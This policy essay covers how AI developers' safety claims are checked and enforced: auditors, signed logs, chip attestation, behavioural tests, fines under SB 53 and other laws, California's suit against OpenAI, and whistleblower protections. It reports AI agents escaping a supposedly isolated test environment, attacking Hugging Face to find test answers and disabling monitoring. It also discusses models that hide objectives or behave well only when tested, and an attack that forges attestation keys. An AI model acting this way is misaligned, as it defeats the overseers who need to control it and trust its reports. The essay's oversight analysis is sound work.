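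| Checker | Who chooses and pays it | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The developer | In Illinois, a legal right to the materials it reasonably needs | Wants the developer to hire it again |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Depends on the licensing law | Same, though it can lose its licence |
| Embedded assessor | The developer chooses, on terms the two agree | Close to an employee's | The developer can end the arrangement |
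| Industry body | Member companies, through fees | Set by its rules and the supervising agency | Members help to govern it |
| State inspector | The state | Legal powers, if lawmakers grant them | Few experts, and possible local pressure |

A legislator can combine these checks. A private auditor is good enough for dates and counts if the state assigns it, pays it from a common fund and repeats part of its work. The New York and Illinois laws both provide for charging large developers the cost of administering the laws, so the fund would not need a new kind of charge. Embedded assessors are more useful for things that records don't show well, such as whether reviewers had time to read what they approved.

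### What signed logs and chips can prove

Some of the checking could be automatic. In a signed log, the computer gives each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each night, it can't change earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the regulator's copy.

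This would have exposed the backdated review of model B. An entry for a review signed on 2 May would have affected the fingerprint that the regulator received that night. If the company inserted the entry on 19 May, its log would no longer match that fingerprint.

The log proves when someone made an entry, but not that the entry was true. A manager could record a review on 2 May without having read anything. The log could also be incomplete, because a model that staff ran outside the recorded system would not appear in it.

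Hardware attestation helps check whether the model that staff used was the one that passed review. A protected part of a chip computes a fingerprint of the software and model weights that the machine loads, then signs it with a key that outsiders can recognise. The checker compares this fingerprint with that of the reviewed model. A match is strong evidence that the two models are the same.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, because even the smallest change to the weights produces a completely different fingerprint. The checker learns that the model changed, but not whether it received a trivial correction or a month of further training. If only 95,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips can attest to what they are running, someone still has to find out what the other 5,000 are doing, perhaps from purchase records and electricity use.

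The company also has physical control of the machines. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys from servers by tapping the connection to their memory with inexpensive equipment. With a stolen key, a company could sign false measurements, although whoever carried out the attack would have to keep it secret.

Most of safety governance depends on facts about people, which none of these tools can establish. A signature can show that the chief executive's account approved a release at 4:12 p.m., but not whether the chief executive or an assistant pressed the button, whether a safety researcher had objected by phone, or whether anyone would have dared to refuse. The tools are most useful for making dates and model identities hard to dispute, so that human checkers can spend their time on interviews and files.

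### Whether tests of behaviour can support safety claims

Even if a checker confirms that a genuine safety review took place on time, the review may not support the company's claims about what it found. Most reviews rely heavily on behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks and watch what it does. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, won't deceive people or lacks a catastrophic capability.

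The argument that behavioural tests cannot prove a danger is absent is sound, but tests can still change our estimate of how likely the danger is. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that their tests would expose it 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 4%. If the model can recognise tests and behave well in them, the tests might expose the objective only 5% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9.5%. The argument is therefore strongest for models that can tell when they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model shows demographic bias.

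Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 10 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe with those rates will flag about 10 deceptive responses and about 1,000 honest ones. Evaluators also need examples of deception to build the probe, and an objective nobody has thought of may produce different patterns. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

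The paper is less convincing about what the law demands. It compares the access that 21 laws and other policies seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. SB 53 gets the worst rating, but it requires a developer to describe its approach and summarise its assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The paper's own table lists the same kinds of accepted evidence for SB 53 as for the EU's AI Act, which gets a milder rating. Because the paper separates what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, the rating is better read as a warning about how people may interpret a developer's summary. The access figures also predate the embedded assessors. One of OpenAI's four, Goodfire, specialises in studying models' internal workings, though the benefit depends on what OpenAI lets it examine.

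The argument doesn't affect most governance claims. Whether staff used a model before its review depends on what people did and when, which the model can't hide by behaving well in a test. The argument does mean that an auditor can sign "The review took place on 9 March and relied on behavioural tests" but should not sign "The company verified that the model has no hidden objectives", however orderly the files. Seth and Sankarapu propose legal limits on how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. A disclosure rule could start by requiring developers to state what kind of evidence they have each time they claim that a model lacks some dangerous property.

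## Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers

If an assessor discovers that a developer backdated a safety review, this will deter other developers only if the lie has consequences for the company, which depend largely on the penalty for false statements. The chance of discovery depends partly on employees, because a lie may not show in the records and may come out only if someone who knows about it speaks up.

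### When lying pays

A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter lying, the penalty must therefore exceed the gain divided by that chance. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in general in 1968.

Suppose a chief executive overruled a safety objection, and reporting this would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $50 million in profit. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of frauds at large American listed companies come to light. If lies about safety come to light at the same rate and the state can prove half of those, the chance of a penalty is one in six, and the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to make lying unprofitable. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of about $167,000.

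Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If audits raised the chance of catching a lie to one half, a $100 million fine would be enough to offset a $50 million gain. But a $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if the state caught every lie.

Heavy penalties also benefit honest companies, because they give readers more reason to believe them. Suppose developers file 100 quarterly reports stating that leaders overruled no safety objections, and 60 of the reports are true. A reader should give any one report a 60% chance of being true. If a heavier penalty makes 30 of the 40 false reports truthful, 70 reports still make that claim, and about 86% of those are true.

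Companies caught lying may also lose their reputation. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances. Lost reputation cost these companies about 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that when companies broke environmental laws, their share value fell by about the size of the legal penalties, so they lost almost nothing from damage to their reputation.

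The difference probably depends on who was harmed. Investors stop trusting a company that lied to them, while people living near a polluting factory often do no business with it that they could withdraw. Many potential victims of AI are in the same position as those neighbors, so the legal penalty has to provide most of the deterrence.

### What the laws charge for a false statement

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer can't be fined under it for lying, even though lying violates the law.

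The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists a cut from $10 million among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate it would earn the original $10 million in about 80 minutes, so restoring the old cap would not help much.

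The table compares the maximum penalties. The last column shows how long a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would take to earn each amount.

| Law | What it penalises | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | False statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, and other breaches of the law | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Breaches of the act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 |
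| EU AI Act | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, including misleading answers to official requests | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | About one second |
| US securities law | Material falsehoods that mislead investors | No fixed limit on what investors can recover in total | Depends on their losses |

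Only the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with turnover of $50 billion in the previous year could owe up to $1.5 billion, and even a one in thirty chance of paying that much would cancel out a $50 million gain from lying. But the European Commission may rarely charge the maximum. It can also fine a company for answering a formal request incompletely, so a developer that withholds information instead of lying still risks a fine.

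SB 53's ban on false statements does not cover a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This fairly protects a chief executive who reported that every model had passed review because the safety team's records showed it. It should not protect one who never checked, because that would not be reasonable. The committee's analysis mentions no duty to correct a statement that turns out to be wrong, and it describes amended incident reports as optional. A rule should require a company to correct an error within a few days of discovering it, and treat silence after that as a new false statement.

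Securities law is sometimes stricter. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can generally recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For most other statements, they have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. Executives who knowingly lie can also go to prison.

Investors used these rules against Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch mine and had told them that its safety record was good. After the 2010 explosion at the mine, they sued, alleging that this claim was false, and won a $265 million settlement. The money compensated investors for the fall in the share price and did not go to the families of the miners who died. Investors could recover nothing for a lie that never affected the share price.

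Prosecutors also charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a statement that the company did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules. The jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of misleading investors. Proving that a company did not "strive" to comply is harder than proving that its injury count was false.

### California's suit against OpenAI

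On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and it found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

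The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's practice did not match its public assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

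The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. To prove this, the state would need to show what the policies required and what staff did, and most of that evidence is in OpenAI's files.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them. Some of the others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. A rule that defined a loss of control and required a quarterly count would have made it much harder to dispute which incidents OpenAI should have disclosed.

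The California Attorney General further alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, so the state apparently had a number from the company without the records needed to check it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. A court has yet to decide the case.

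The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Neither Xinhua nor *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still come up indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice. But the state is seeking that law's fines of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million.

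California found that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's ban on false statements about risk is similarly limited to catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. New York's original bill might have too. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it counted events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

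The state has to prove different things for each claim. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it generally needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI made them in good faith. The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's statements, so a court could order the company to change its testing even if all of them were true.

The size of the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be about $265,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and those profits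 could be far larger than the penalties.

But the suit may do little to clarify SB 53. Unless the state invokes that law, the court won't need to decide when a developer has failed to follow its framework, or which false statements about a framework are reasonable mistakes.

### Why companies may promise less

The state is suing OpenAI partly over assurances that the company did not have to give, and it is using OpenAI's voluntary disclosures as evidence. Boone writes that the complaint cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that their company should publish less. A duty to answer specific questions would limit this problem.

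A similar problem arises when the law holds a company to its own framework, because this rewards companies that promise little or write vaguely. Courts may strengthen this incentive. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to following the rules while allegedly breaking them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

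An early dispute of this kind arose under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. The dispute was about whether the wording of OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any such model, or only for one that could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Clearer wording would have made compliance easier to check, but it would also have given OpenAI less room to defend itself.

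Some signs suggest that companies are limiting what they can be sued for. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

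This evidence is weak, because companies were already diluting their frameworks before the law applied. Anthropic cited competition, not legal risk, as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Comparing each company's binding and voluntary documents clause by clause, before and after January 2026, would make the law's effect easier to judge.

Higher fines would give companies more reason to promise less. A $1 million fine gives a large developer little reason to lie less or promise less, but a fine of 3% of turnover could lead it to do both. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by punishing broken promises less severely than lies. A company that departed from its framework and reported it within 30 days might owe a small fine or none, while one that hid the same departure could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies could then make ambitious promises without risking a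 huge fine if they fell short and reported it.

Leniency for companies that report departures from their safety frameworks would also let them break any promise, as long as they admitted it. The state therefore needs minimum standards, like those California's government recommended in November, that a company can't avoid by admitting a violation or rewriting its framework.

OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not another incident in the complaint,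 in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords.

### Who can safely speak up

Employees often know about a false statement long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The employees need only have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

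Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports that covered employees send to the state.

Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's AI bill before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had also excluded most people who work for AI companies. An engineer who trains models may see staff using a model before its safety review, but would be covered only if managing the risk of such incidents was part of the job.

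An older California law narrows that gap by protecting all employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. If the company had publicly claimed that no one used the model before its review, the engineer could report the claim as a suspected breach of SB 53. The engineer has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. For example, a company that hides a theft of model weights may not be breaking SB 53 if nobody has been hurt, so an engineer who told the state about the theft might have no protection under either law.

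The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, dangers to the public that a company has failed to address, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. Companies could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights.

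The ban on such contracts matters because an employee's shares can be worth much more than their salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported these terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares, though the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

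### Whether employees expose fraud, and whether rewards help

In 2010 Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

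Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds when they could earn money by doing so. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

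Congress extended whistleblower rewards to cover securities fraud in 2010. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties because of a tip, it pays the informant 10% to 30% of the money. By 2024 it had paid out more than $2 billion. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies whose staff gained a new incentive to report with companies whose staff could already earn rewards under state laws. They estimated that the SEC's programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely.

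Rewards could lead employees to go straight to the government instead of giving the company a chance to fix the problem. To reduce this risk, the SEC treats a tip as received on the date the employee reported it internally, if the employee comes to the SEC within 120 days of that date. Rewards may also attract weak tips, which someone has to sort through.

An Anthropic employee who reports a lie in the company's prospectus could already qualify for an SEC reward. SB 53 offers no reward, and copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little. The SEC pays at most 30% of the sanctions collected, and only in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. A single fine under SB 53 can't exceed $1 million, so it would not meet that threshold, and 30% of it would be at most $300,000. A researcher with $5 million in shares who thinks there is a 40% chance of losing them by speaking up would face an expected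 loss of $2 million, more than six times the largest possible reward.

An award of 10% of a $1.5 billion fine would be $150 million, which is more than any whistleblower needs and might tempt people to exaggerate. Legislators could instead set a fixed award large enough to replace several years' pay and lost shares, funded by the fees that developers already owe under laws such as New York's. Employees could then receive an award without waiting for the harm or the fine to become enormous.

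Developers should also have to publish how many reports their internal channels receive and what happened to them. A higher number of reports does not necessarily mean a worse company. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied the internal reporting systems of more than 1,000 American listed companies and found that those that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. If a developer has hundreds of safety staff and receives no reports in a year, it may have a channel they do not trust.
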